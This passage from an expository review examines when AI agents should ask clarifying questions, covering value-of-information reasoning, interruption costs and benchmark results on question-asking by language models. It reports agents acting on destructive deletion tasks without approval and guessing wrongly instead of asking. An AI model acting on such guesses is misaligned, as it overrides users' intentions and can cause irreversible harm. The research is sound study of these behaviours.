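Neither theory favours asking. If the risk-averse theory is correct, Rita will keep the sticker, which is a loss by expected utility. Under the risk-averse theory, the oracle's answer is one more gamble. Averaging the two columns doesn't make asking the best option either. Asking comes out best only if each theory is used to evaluate the cases in which it is correct, as in the last column.

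Russell then shows that this solution creates another problem. Suppose Rico can have 23 for certain or take a gamble. If expected utility is correct, the gamble also pays 23. If the risk-averse theory is correct, the gamble depends on two coin tosses. It pays 32 if the first coin lands tails, 96 if both land heads, and nothing if the first lands heads and the second lands tails.

Under the risk-averse theory, the gamble is worth 22 before the first flip, so Rico should take the certain 23. But after seeing the first coin, the gamble is worth 24 if it landed heads and 32 if it landed tails, so Rico would gamble either way. Since looking would lead to gambling, Rico should refuse to look at the coin. So if risk aversion might be rational, an agent can't always value both answers about the right theory and answers about ordinary facts. Russell finds this conflict puzzling and doesn't settle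 which side to give up.

The conflict is much less of a problem for an agent that is unsure what a person wants. As Russell notes, the conflict comes from theories that treat risk differently. It doesn't arise if the agent is uncertain only about how valuable the outcomes are and maximises expected utility across the possibilities. The readings of "clean up" differ only in how valuable they make each outcome, so the agent can treat the person's intention like any other unknown fact. Its reasons for not asking are then the drawbacks of asking.

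### What a question costs

Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, which they describe as a first approximation. In practice, much of the burden may come from the interruption itself. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that the effect of an interruption depends on its timing, and that people need time to recover from a badly timed one.

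A fixed penalty for each interruption changes which questions are worth asking. Suppose an interruption subtracts 1 point and each option the person has to consider subtracts 0.2. Asking only about deletion would gain 0.4 and lose 1.2, so the agent shouldn't do it. Asking about tidying would gain 3.0 and lose the same 1.2. If the agent asks about tidying, adding deletion as an option gains another 0.4 and loses only 0.2. An agent should therefore collect small questions and ask them together when it has a good reason to interrupt.

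Waiting for an answer can do more harm than interrupting someone to ask. Suppose the person has gone home and will answer in the morning. If the agent waits, it will score 10 minus whatever is lost by leaving the folder untidy overnight. It could instead archive the reports now, send the question and correct the work later if necessary. If a late correction is worth 7 to someone who wanted tidying and 9 to someone who wanted deletion, acting now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.1 × 9 = 9.0. Waiting is better only if the delay loses less than 1 point. If the agent's default were to delete the files, it would have to wait, because a late answer couldn't bring them back.

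The person may also not answer. If the agent will archive the reports when it gets no reply, a 50% chance of a reply halves the value of the three-way question to 1.7, while the loss from waiting stays the same. The agent should decide in advance how long to wait and what to do afterwards. It should not treat silence as permission, since the person may not have seen "Should I delete them?"

Even an occasional wrong answer can make a question worthless. Suppose the person misreads a yes-or-no question 5% of the time and gives the opposite answer. The value of the tidying question then falls from 3.0 to about 2.5, and the value of the deletion question falls from 0.4 to zero. After a yes to the deletion question, the probability that the person wants deletion is only 68%, because most people who receive the question don't want deletion and some of them answer yes by mistake. Deleting the files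 would then have an expected utility of about −25, so the agent should archive them whatever the answer. To make a yes more useful, the agent could ask a question that is harder to misread, such as "Should I permanently delete these 30 reports?"

A partial answer is still evidence of what the person meant. If the person replies "just make it look neater", tidying becomes more likely, but archiving would also make the folder look neater. The agent should update its credences and check whether the remaining uncertainty still matters, since it may not need to ask again.

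Questions can also intrude on people's privacy. Dong and colleagues warn that an agent trying to reduce its uncertainty may ask for sensitive information, such as medical symptoms, and that frequent questions can erode trust. They want agents to collect as little data as possible and let users decline questions. In the shared folder, "May I delete these?" is better than "Why do you want them gone?" because the answer to the second question might reveal a dismissal or a legal dispute. Knowing the reason might help the agent predict what the person wants, but the agent only needs to know whether to delete the files.

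### Asking early or partway through

The value of an answer also changes as the agent works. Gulati and colleagues propose an upper limit:

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of the work so far that depends on the answer)

If 40% of the agent's actions so far depend on whether to archive, tidy or delete, a question that was worth 3.4 at the start is now worth at most 2.04. The formula assumes that the agent can't undo its earlier work, so it underestimates the value of asking about reversible changes. It also counts actions instead of damage, even though one delete command may be a tiny share of the work and still destroy most of the value.

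The researchers measured the effect of timing by supplying the correct information at different points in 84 tasks that lacked it. They measured progress against the number of actions the agent normally took with complete instructions. The agents couldn't ask questions. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on two sets of tasks. MCP-Atlas has short tasks that use software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro has real programming problems. "Goal" means the instruction didn't make the desired result clear, and "input" means it didn't specify which data to use.

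| When the information arrived | Goal, MCP-Atlas | Input, MCP-Atlas | Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | Input, SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the instruction | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

On MCP-Atlas, information about the goal was almost as useful after 10% of the task as at the start, but it had lost most of its value by 30%. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions and usually have one right approach, so an agent that starts with the wrong tools has little time to recover. Information about inputs was less valuable at the start and lost value more gradually, perhaps because agents can find some of it on their own.

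Gulati and colleagues' conclusion that an answer in the second half of a task is worse than none holds for answers about inputs on MCP-Atlas, but not for answers about the goal. Late answers about the goal made almost no difference on MCP-Atlas and helped considerably on the programming problems, where they raised the success rate from 46% to 71% even after 90% of the task. Code is easier to revise than many other kinds of work, which may explain the difference.

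The exact figures are uncertain because each column covers fewer than 30 combinations of task and model. On the programming problems, agents that received the input early did better than those that had it from the start, probably by chance. On a third group of tasks, set in a simulated company, agents rarely succeeded even with complete instructions, so timing made little difference. The experiment always supplied correct answers without anyone having to ask, so the results show the most a question could achieve.

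Late answers also waste work. In the simulated company, none of the agents' actions before the 10% point were unnecessary compared with a run that had complete instructions. By the 90% point, almost 22% were unnecessary, though some of those may still have helped the agents understand the task.

An agent that asks at the very start may ask about something it could have found out for itself. If a quick look at the shared folder has a 50% chance of showing where the archive is, looking first avoids half of the interruptions that asking immediately would cause. The models that Gulati and colleagues observed, however, tended to ask about goals too late, if at all.

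The best time to ask depends on which step needs the answer. An agent told to deal with old reports should ask whether to archive or tidy them before it starts. A question about which subfolder to use can wait until the agent has looked at the folder. If it needs permission to delete reports, it can find them first, so that the person can see exactly which files would be deleted.

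## What language models do when an instruction is ambiguous

A good agent cleaning up the shared folder would ask whether to archive, tidy or delete the reports, and skip the question about storage space. In experiments up to late 2026, most language models asked clarifying questions too rarely unless prompted to. Many of their questions were about details that didn't matter or that the user had already given.

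### How researchers build a test

Most tests start with a task that has a complete instruction and an automatic way to check the result. The researchers remove some details from the instruction and compare three conditions: the complete instruction, the shortened one, and the shortened one with a tool for asking the user questions. A second language model usually plays the user and answers from the complete instruction.

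Suppose an agent completes 80% of tasks with the complete instruction, 40% with the shortened one, and 60% with the shortened one when it can ask questions. Removing the details lowers its completion rate by 40 percentage points, and letting it ask recovers half of that. The agent may have lost the other half because it didn't ask, asked about the wrong thing, or ignored the answer, so researchers also have to examine its questions.

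The test is useful only if the missing details matter. *LHAW*, published in February 2026, used a language model to pick out details that could be removed and to estimate how much the task depended on each one and how easily an agent could guess it. Agents then attempted each shortened task several times. If they never succeeded, the researchers classed the missing detail as critical. If the agents succeeded and reached the same result every time, they could evidently work out the detail.

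Removing a detail can also turn one clear task into another. For example, "Find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "Find all users", which gives an agent no reason to ask for clarification. *LHAW* drops a shortened task if every attempt ends in the same wrong result and a language model judges that the result matches the new wording.

Tests of this kind cover missing details more than rival readings, which *LHAW* leaves out. But the researchers also replaced details with vague phrases such as "the file". The vague phrases could be harder for agents than missing details, because agents often guessed confidently and wrongly. "Clean up" may be difficult for the same reason, since it looks like a complete instruction.

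### Vague reports of software problems

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the current version of a study of coding agents, used 500 reports of problems in 12 Python projects. Reviewers had already confirmed that each report contained enough detail for a fix. GPT-4o condensed each report into a summary meant to be too vague for an agent to solve the problem. GPT-4o also played the user, with access to the original report, the developers' discussion and the names of the files that needed changing.

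In the first experiment, the prompt told the agents that details were missing and that they had to ask for them. All six models solved more problems after asking than without asking, but fewer than with the complete report. After asking, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many problems as it did with complete reports, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 about 80%, DeepSeek-v2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. Haiku had the largest relative gain from asking, 74%, going from about 15% of the problems solved to 27%.

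The second experiment tested whether the models could tell when to ask. Each agent received either the complete report or the summary, and one of three prompts. The neutral prompt told the agent to ask if anything was unclear, and the strongest said the agent's success depended on having all the details. In each table cell, the first number is the share of complete reports for which the model asked needlessly, and the second is the share of summaries for which it failed to ask.

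| Model | Neutral prompt | Moderate encouragement | Strong encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8%, 44% | 10%, 42% | 3%, 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0%, 81% | 24%, 9% | 36%, 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0%, 97% | 2%, 90% | 6%, 66% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 30%, 31% | 8%, 83% | 4%, 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46%, 57% | 95%, 9% | 93%, 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% |

Only the two Sonnet models ever made the right choice more than 80% of the time. Qwen 3 Coder never asked anything, although it normally solves these problems about as well as Sonnet 4. The models almost never asked questions when the prompt didn't mention them. When the prompt encouraged questions, Llama asked about nearly every report, while DeepSeek-v2 asked less the more it was encouraged.

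The summaries should have been easy to recognise as incomplete. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared them with real reports that reviewers had marked as too vague, and found that the real reports usually kept more error messages, code and other technical details. An agent may find it harder to notice a gap in those reports.

The experiment also used equal numbers of complete and vague reports. If only one instruction in ten were vague, then out of every 100 instructions, Sonnet 3.5 with moderate encouragement would ask for clarification on about 9 of the 10 vague ones and about 22 of the 90 clear ones. Roughly 70% of its questions would be unnecessary, compared with about 25% for Sonnet 4 with strong encouragement.

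The models also differed in what they asked. The Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked an average of about four questions, mostly about things they couldn't find in it. Qwen asked six and got only slightly more information. Even when the user told it which files to change, it often searched for them again. DeepSeek-v2 asked about technical details that the user didn't know, and Llama asked general questions, such as whether there were any known workarounds.

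### What the questions achieved

The newest models in that study date from mid-2025. *LHAW* tested five slightly later models on 285 shortened tasks from the three collections that Gulati and colleagues used in their timing experiment. The table covers two of them, MCP-Atlas (short tasks with software tools) and SWE-Bench Pro (programming problems). The scores show how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

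| Model and tasks | Complete instruction | Details missing | Details missing, can ask | Attempts with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, MCP-Atlas | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2, MCP-Atlas | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MCP-Atlas | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, MCP-Atlas | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, MCP-Atlas | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |
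| GPT-5.2, SWE-Bench Pro | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, SWE-Bench Pro | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, SWE-Bench Pro | 93% | 69% | 73% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, SWE-Bench Pro | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

On the programming problems, GPT-5.2 gained 22 points from asking questions, reaching 91% and overtaking Sonnet 4.5, which gained nothing. That 91% is higher than GPT-5.2's score with complete instructions, but the comparison isn't exact because some of the original problems appear in several shortened versions.

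Small differences in these scores may be due to chance. Gemini 3 Flash asked no questions about the programming problems, yet when the tool was available, its score changed by one point and its average score for partial progress rose by 7 points.

Being able to ask questions helped Opus 4.5 more when more details were missing from the task. With one detail removed from an MCP-Atlas task, the model succeeded 60.5% of the time, and being able to ask added 13.2 points. With two removed, it succeeded 38.7% of the time, and being able to ask added 41.9 points.

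Models that asked selectively usually gained more per question. On MCP-Atlas, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 needed more than twice as many questions. In the third collection, set in a simulated company, Gemini 3 Pro asked in 18% of its attempts and gained six times as much per question as GPT-5.2, which asked in 87%.

But the gain per question is a poor guide to which agent is better. An agent that asks only its best question can have a high average while skipping many others worth asking. In the simulated company, GPT-5.2 still had the larger total gain, 6.5 points to 4.8. On the programming problems, it asked the most questions and also gained the most per question.

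*LHAW* also used a language model to review the models' questions. The reviewing model judged that GPT-5.2 asked for too much in 38% of the attempts in which it asked anything, and that the two Gemini models asked for too little in about 30% of theirs. Its most common criticism was that a message contained several questions, though asking them together can save the person a second interruption.

### Whether agents ask more when mistakes are worse

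An agent should be more willing to ask when a wrong guess would do more damage. Ji and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with 69 software-maintenance tasks, many of which involved deleting something. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the object, and whether a mistake would affect a contained test system or a shared live one. The agents could act without approval.

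The potential damage barely affected how often the agents acted. Across five combinations of model and harness, they acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, running in Claude Code, asked questions in 42% of runs on contained systems and 47% on shared ones.

The agents asked more often when it was unclear which object the user meant, but they still often guessed. When the instruction identified the object exactly, 68% of the runs in which they acted ended with the right change and no others. With the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one", only 9% did.

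Ji and colleagues suggest that when an instruction's object is unclear, the agent has a specific question to ask, such as which of three branches to delete, while the danger of an action doesn't by itself indicate a missing fact. But an agent that is fairly sure of the object can still ask for confirmation before deleting anything.

The software that runs the model, called a harness, also affects how often it asks. The same small OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness and 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a trial run. In October 2026, Huang and colleagues found a similar difference with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. On incomplete instructions, agents asked in an average of 26.6% of runs in one harness and 8.5–10.7% in the other three. How often a model asks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which harness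 was used.

Huang and colleagues left the agents' questions unanswered and estimated how much answers would have helped. They replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the complete task. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the limits were missing, because agents rarely asked about limits. Real answers would probably have helped less, since the estimate assumes that one exchange would supply everything missing.

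### Questions about facts that matter

A test that rewards an agent for asking questions may not show whether it asked the right ones. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, addressed this by calculating how much each missing fact matters. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, appeared in November 2026 and has 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. The agent receives a request and incomplete records, and a simulated user, called the operator, has the missing facts.

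In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. According to the records, vehicle 1 must be back by 11:40, but today its deadline is 10:00, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 also has a new deadline, 10:40, but this doesn't change the best plan. The two facts sound equally important, so an agent that asks about the first more often than the second is probably thinking about its plan. The researchers call the irrelevant fact a *twin*.

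They measure what a fact is worth by its *regret*:

regret(fact) = the smallest possible value, over all plans, of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true)

The loss is 0 for the best possible plan and 1 for a plan that can't be carried out. Otherwise, it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to 1. A regret of 0 means one plan is best either way, so the agent gains nothing by asking.

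A fact can change the result without being worth asking about. In a sweet-making task, a change in the price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best recipe the same, so the regret from not knowing the new price is 0. The new price of maltose changes the best recipe, and the regret from not knowing it is 0.093.

The regret also depends on what else the agent knows. The deadline for vehicle 1 has a regret of 0.353 if the agent has only the records, but 0.007 if it knows all the other facts. An unwritten 25-minute limit on each ride has a regret of 0 in the first case and 0.141 in the second. An agent therefore can't rank all its questions at the start and work down the list.

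Unlike the value of information, regret doesn't depend on probabilities. A fact with a high regret may not be worth asking about if it is almost certainly false. But if the regret is 0, the question is worthless however likely the fact is, so the twins are a fair comparison.

Tang, Fan and colleagues told the agents that their first plan would count. If the operator rejected it, they could revise it twice. The table shows the results for the four models. The last two columns give the share of each kind of fact that the agent learned before its first plan.

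| Model | Questions per task | First plan infeasible | Final plan infeasible | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 42% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 44% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 44% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 58% | 3% | 0% |

When the models had all the facts at the start, their first plans were infeasible on only 5–28% of tasks. Most failures therefore came from missing information, although some models struggled with the largest tasks even with complete information.

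The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39–52% of the relevant facts and 32–41% of the twins, so their questions only slightly favored the relevant facts. On 17 of the larger tasks, that preference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task there, but learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins.

The test is harder than ordinary work because the operator answers only questions about a specific object. An agent that asks "Is anything different today?" learns nothing, whereas a real dispatcher might well answer, "Yes, vehicle 1 has to be back by ten." Without this rule, one question could reveal every fact and the test would be pointless. But the rule also makes the failure rates better for comparing models than for predicting how often a plan would fail in a real office.

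Another test from autumn 2026 also found that models often ask about the wrong things. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) has agents operate a computer for simulated users with different personalities, who leave some requirements out. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, 53% were about one the user had already stated, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement.

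Agents often failed to meet a requirement even after asking about it. On the information tasks, they asked about an omitted requirement 33 times and met it in only 10 of those cases. When the original request included the same requirements, agents met them 61% of the time. The sample is small, and agents may have asked more often about difficult tasks, but the results suggest that some of the benefit of asking is lost before the work is finished.

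### Simulated users and real people

All these results depend on who answers the agent's questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues used a simulated user to supply information under controlled conditions, and acknowledged that it might be more cooperative than a real person. This is the main threat to the validity of such tests, because an agent may seem good at asking questions only because the simulated user is very helpful.

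Tang, Fan and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions on 22 of the smaller planning tasks. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. A language model playing the operator with an ordinary prompt left out that fact 7% of the time. An agent that receives the correction along with the rejection doesn't have to work out what to ask next.

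Testing only with the simulated operator would have made the agent's first plans look considerably worse than they were with people, and its final plans slightly better. The same agent's first plan was infeasible in 48.5% of runs with the simulated operator and 32.9% of sessions with people. After revisions, the plan was infeasible in 6.1% of runs and 7.6% of sessions.

The researchers then built a more realistic operator. The program, rather than the language model, chooses whether to accept, reject, hint or correct, using the frequencies the researchers had seen in people. The language model then picks the relevant facts and writes the reply. The new operator left out the correcting fact 48% of the time, and its average difference from people on 11 measures was about half that of the ordinary operator. The results for the four models in the table come from this version.

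Switching operators didn't change the main finding. On 24 tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's first plan was infeasible 14 times with the ordinary operator and 16 times with the realistic one, compared with once or twice when it had all the facts. However, the 19 people were also playing a role, with written notes and optional hints about which fact a question concerned, and they were supposed to follow the same rule about specific questions.

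A larger study found that simulated customers make an agent look more successful than it is with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and shop tasks, then repeated the tasks with 31 simulated users. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one of them.

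Their transcripts show some of the reasons. Simulated customers tended to give their full name, email address and order number at once, while a person might just say they needed help with a return. About 29% of people's messages were very short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. People were also less polite and more likely to blame the agent when something went wrong. An agent may have to ask a real customer for details several times, even if it rarely needs to ask a simulated one.

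Neither choosing a stronger model nor describing real customers in the prompt reliably solves the problem. When Zhou and colleagues added such descriptions to GPT-5 mini's prompt on 50 tasks, some habits became more lifelike, but the overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

The bias varies by task and user, so subtracting a fixed number of points from every simulated score would not correct the results. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, January 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing the model that played the user changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Simulated users made agents look worse than they were on difficult tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. They were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American English.

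Simulated users can also make things up. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78% of the simulated users' answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted the task. Cases with a contradictory answer averaged 0.14, compared with 0.29 for the others. A low score after an agent asks a question may therefore be due to the simulated user's answer.

Real people make mistakes, so a good test needs planned wrong answers. *The First Step of Decision Making* (2026) uses a simulated user that follows one of six scripts. It may answer fully, give only part of the answer, rely on memory, use an outdated record, report conflicting facts or say that it can't find the information. In most scripts, it can correct itself if the agent asks again. Researchers can therefore test whether an agent checks a doubtful answer before deleting anything.

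Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller, varied set of tasks with people. If the agents rank differently with people, the simulated scores reflect the simulator more than the agents.

### What a good test should score

A test of when models ask for clarification needs both complete and incomplete instructions. In the study by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, Llama 3.1, when strongly encouraged to ask questions, asked about 94% of the vague reports and 93% of the complete ones. If the study had used only vague reports, Llama 3.1 with that encouragement would have looked like the best model.

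Researchers should also record what the agent does instead of asking. *AgentHabit* (2026) distinguishes asking and waiting, asking while carrying on, acting on a stated assumption, acting on an unstated one, and leaving out the part of the work that depends on the missing fact. An agent that archives the old reports and says how it understood "clean up" should score higher than one that archives them without comment, even though neither asked.

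Sometimes an agent should ask for approval or report that a task is impossible, rather than ask for details. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) includes both kinds of task as well as underspecified ones. The best system completed 48.6% of the 516 tasks.

Evaluations should score first and final results separately. In Ask2Decide, GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, yet its share of infeasible plans fell from 98% to 58% after the operator rejected them. That improvement is useful when the agent is only proposing a plan. If the agent has already deleted the reports, a rejection comes too late, so only the first result counts.

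Reporting the best of several attempts hides unreliable behaviour. Huang and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 39.9% of the incomplete tasks in *AM-Bench*, but succeeded in all three on only 11.0%. The scores in the *LHAW* table also count at least one success in three attempts, so someone who gives an agent a single chance to clean up a folder should expect a lower success rate.

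Automatic checks can misjudge success as well. In the customer-service study, people judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The results differed partly because the check couldn't tell a completed task from a request the agent had correctly refused.

Finally, a test should subtract the time spent on questions from the value of the result. Another *LHAW* experiment allows this calculation. Sonnet 4.5 attempted the shortened MCP-Atlas tasks 300 times under each of four prompts, which differed in what they said about the user. The table shows how many minutes the person gains per attempt by letting the agent ask, after subtracting the time spent on its questions. This assumes that a complete task is worth an hour of the person's time and partial progress a proportional share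 of that.

| What the prompt said about the user | Questions in 300 attempts | Added progress | Net gain if a question costs 3 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points | 12.7 | 6.5 | −2.4 |
| Working but available | 241 | 23.8 points | 11.9 | 6.2 | −1.8 |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points | 12.1 | 7.8 | 1.6 |
| Very busy | 124 | 16.7 points | 8.8 | 5.9 | 1.8 |

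Sonnet asked fewer than half as many questions when the prompt described the user as very busy. But if each question takes three minutes of the user's time, the user would have been better off with the agent that asked most. The agent that asked least is better for the user only when each question takes nearly 20 minutes, which might be realistic for someone who has to stop difficult work to answer.

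## Training and instructing models to ask at the right time

Language models may guess so often because of how developers train them. After a model learns to predict text, people or other models compare pairs of its replies and pick the better one, and further training makes replies like the winners more common. Given the instruction "Clean up the old reports", a rater might compare a reply that presents a neatly filled archive with one that asks whether to archive, tidy or delete the files. The archive looks like finished work, and the comparison ends before anyone finds out that the person wanted something else. The question looks like a non-answer because the rater never sees what the model would have done with the person's reply.

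Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) offer this explanation as speculation in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. Automatic graders can create the same bias. If a grader compares each reply with a reference answer, a question scores zero however useful it is.

Training on good examples alone may not teach a model to ask at the right time. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, a small model trained on sample conversations with clarifying questions never asked one in the main test. The newer methods therefore change which behaviour earns a reward.

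### Scoring a reply by what happens next

Zhang, Knox and Choi let the conversation run for another round before scoring the model's first reply. They used questions to which annotators had given different right answers, and simulated a user who wanted each answer. If the model asked a clarifying question, each user responded according to the answer they wanted, and the model then tried to answer. The first reply's score was the share of users who got the answer they wanted, either immediately or after clarification. If answering directly and asking scored the same, answering directly was preferred.

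Suppose three of five people who ask about "football" mean the American game and two mean soccer. A direct answer about the American game satisfies three of them. Asking which sport they mean could satisfy all five, so asking is the better response. If all five meant the American game, both responses would satisfy everyone, and the direct answer would be preferred.

The researchers trained three small models this way and tested them on 1,960 questions from AmbigQA. They scored the models with F1, which combines how many of the right answers a model finds with how many of its answers are right. Compared with training on single replies, the new method raised F1 by 4–5% and made models about 3% more accurate at judging whether to ask.

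The method penalises asking only through the tie-break. It therefore prefers a question that helps one user in a hundred to a direct answer, even though the other 99 have to respond without benefiting. In the shared folder example, asking "Should I delete them?" would satisfy 70% of people, while archiving would satisfy 60%, so the method would favour the question. But the question was worth less than two and a half minutes of the person's time, and answering it would take about three.

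### Rewarding questions that get useful replies

A model can also learn to ask questions but choose unhelpful ones. In an example from *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, a simulated user requests a company's "operating loss carryforward amount" from a table with figures for 2018 and 2019. A model without special training asked for more context, but the user only repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong figure. A model trained with the paper's method, CIGAsk, asked which period the user meant and then answered correctly.

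CIGAsk rewards a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability of the right answer:

reward = 0.3 × (log P(right answer, with the reply) − log P(right answer, without the reply))

If the reply raises the probability from 10% to 40%, its logarithm rises by 1.39 and the reward is about 0.42. If the reply only repeats the request, the reward is close to zero. A frozen copy of the model calculates both probabilities. When the researchers calculated them with the model being trained instead, its own changes altered the scores, and it learned to ask about only 23% of ambiguous requests.

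A second reward depends on whether the model asks when it should. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for answering it without asking. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear request, but gains nothing extra for answering one directly. Both rewards are added to a reward for the final answer. The table shows how a model with 7 billion parameters behaved on questions about financial tables after training with different combinations of these rewards. The last column shows how closely the final answers matched the right ones, from 0 to 1.

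| What earned a reward | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Final answer and useful replies | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Final answer and asking when ambiguous | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| All three | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

The reward for asking when a request is ambiguous had by far the larger effect on how often the model asked. Without it, the model also mishandled more of its questions, for example by answering them itself. The reward for useful replies had the larger effect on how much useful information the model got from its questions.

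The 26.0% in the last row is a bigger problem than it looks, because only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of 100 requests, the model would ask for clarification on about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones, so roughly 60% of its questions would be unnecessary. It asked much less often on two sets of general-knowledge questions from outside its training (5.6% and 9.4%).

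The method also needs someone to label each training request as ambiguous or clear, and it treats all ambiguous requests alike. The penalty for failing to ask is 0.3 whether the missing information is a trivial detail or a figure in a tax return. The reward for the final answer doesn't reflect the stakes either, because it measures only how well the wording matches.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, applied a similar idea to agents that use tools. They trained a separate model, the clarifier, to watch an agent and, after each tool call, either ask the user a question or stay silent. A question earns a reward if the clarifier assigns a higher probability to the user's true goal after the exchange, and silence earns zero.

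They also trained a clarifier with a more familiar reward, a language model's rating of each question. Averaged over shop and airline tasks, agents succeeded 15.4% of the time with no clarifier, 13.2% with the one trained on the model's ratings and 17.8% with the one trained on the user's goal. The clarifier trained on ratings asked more than twice as many questions as the other, so questions that rated well apparently did little to help the agent. However, the samples are small, with only 50 airline tasks, and success rates were low throughout.

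### Comparing asking with going ahead

A reply can be informative without changing what the agent should do, like the answer to the question about storage space. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, therefore measure the benefit of a question directly. During training, CLEAT stops the agent at some point in a task and runs the rest of the task several times. In some runs the agent first asks about a particular detail, and in others it carries on as it normally would. The user's goal is the same in all of them. The value of asking is then

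value = average score after asking − average score after carrying on

The shared folder example shows how this relates to the value of information. Suppose the agent would normally archive the reports. If the person wanted archiving, asking gains nothing, because the score is 10 either way. If they wanted tidying, asking raises the score from 0 to 10, and if they wanted deletion, from 6 to 10. If many users want these three things in proportion to the original credences, the average gain is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 3.4, which equals the value calculated for the three-way question. CLEAT arrives at such averages by trial, without the agent stating any credences.

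CLEAT measures how much an answer helps the agent given how the agent actually uses it, whereas the textbook calculation assumes that the agent makes the best use of it. If the agent ignores what the user tells it, the measured value is zero. During training, questions become more valuable as the agent gets better at using answers, and less valuable as it gets better at finding things out for itself. The researchers therefore kept measuring this value while they trained both the agent and a second model, the controller, which predicts the value of each possible question. When they stopped updating the controller early, average scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points across six kinds of task.

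In use, the controller picks the question with the highest predicted value and asks it if that value is positive. The IN3 test measures whether an agent asks about incomplete instructions and proceeds with complete ones. The trained agent made the right choice 83.95% of the time. The same 4-billion-parameter model was right 65.74% of the time without training and 77.47% after training on example conversations, which was the best alternative. On a set of travel-planning tasks, CLEAT scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative.

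The agent was better at recognising that a request was missing information than at finding out everything it needed. On IN3, it recovered about 68% of the missing details, weighted by importance. On another set of incomplete requests, it resolved every missing point in only 35% of tasks.

Of these training methods, CLEAT is the closest to the rule of asking when the expected gain outweighs the burden of asking. But its scores include a penalty for asking only if the test does. Otherwise the agent asks whenever it predicts even a slight improvement, so a developer would have to subtract a realistic amount from the score for the user's time. The method also relies on a fixed list of possible questions, and it requires replaying the same situation many times, which is hard with a live user.

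### Which details to ask a programmer for

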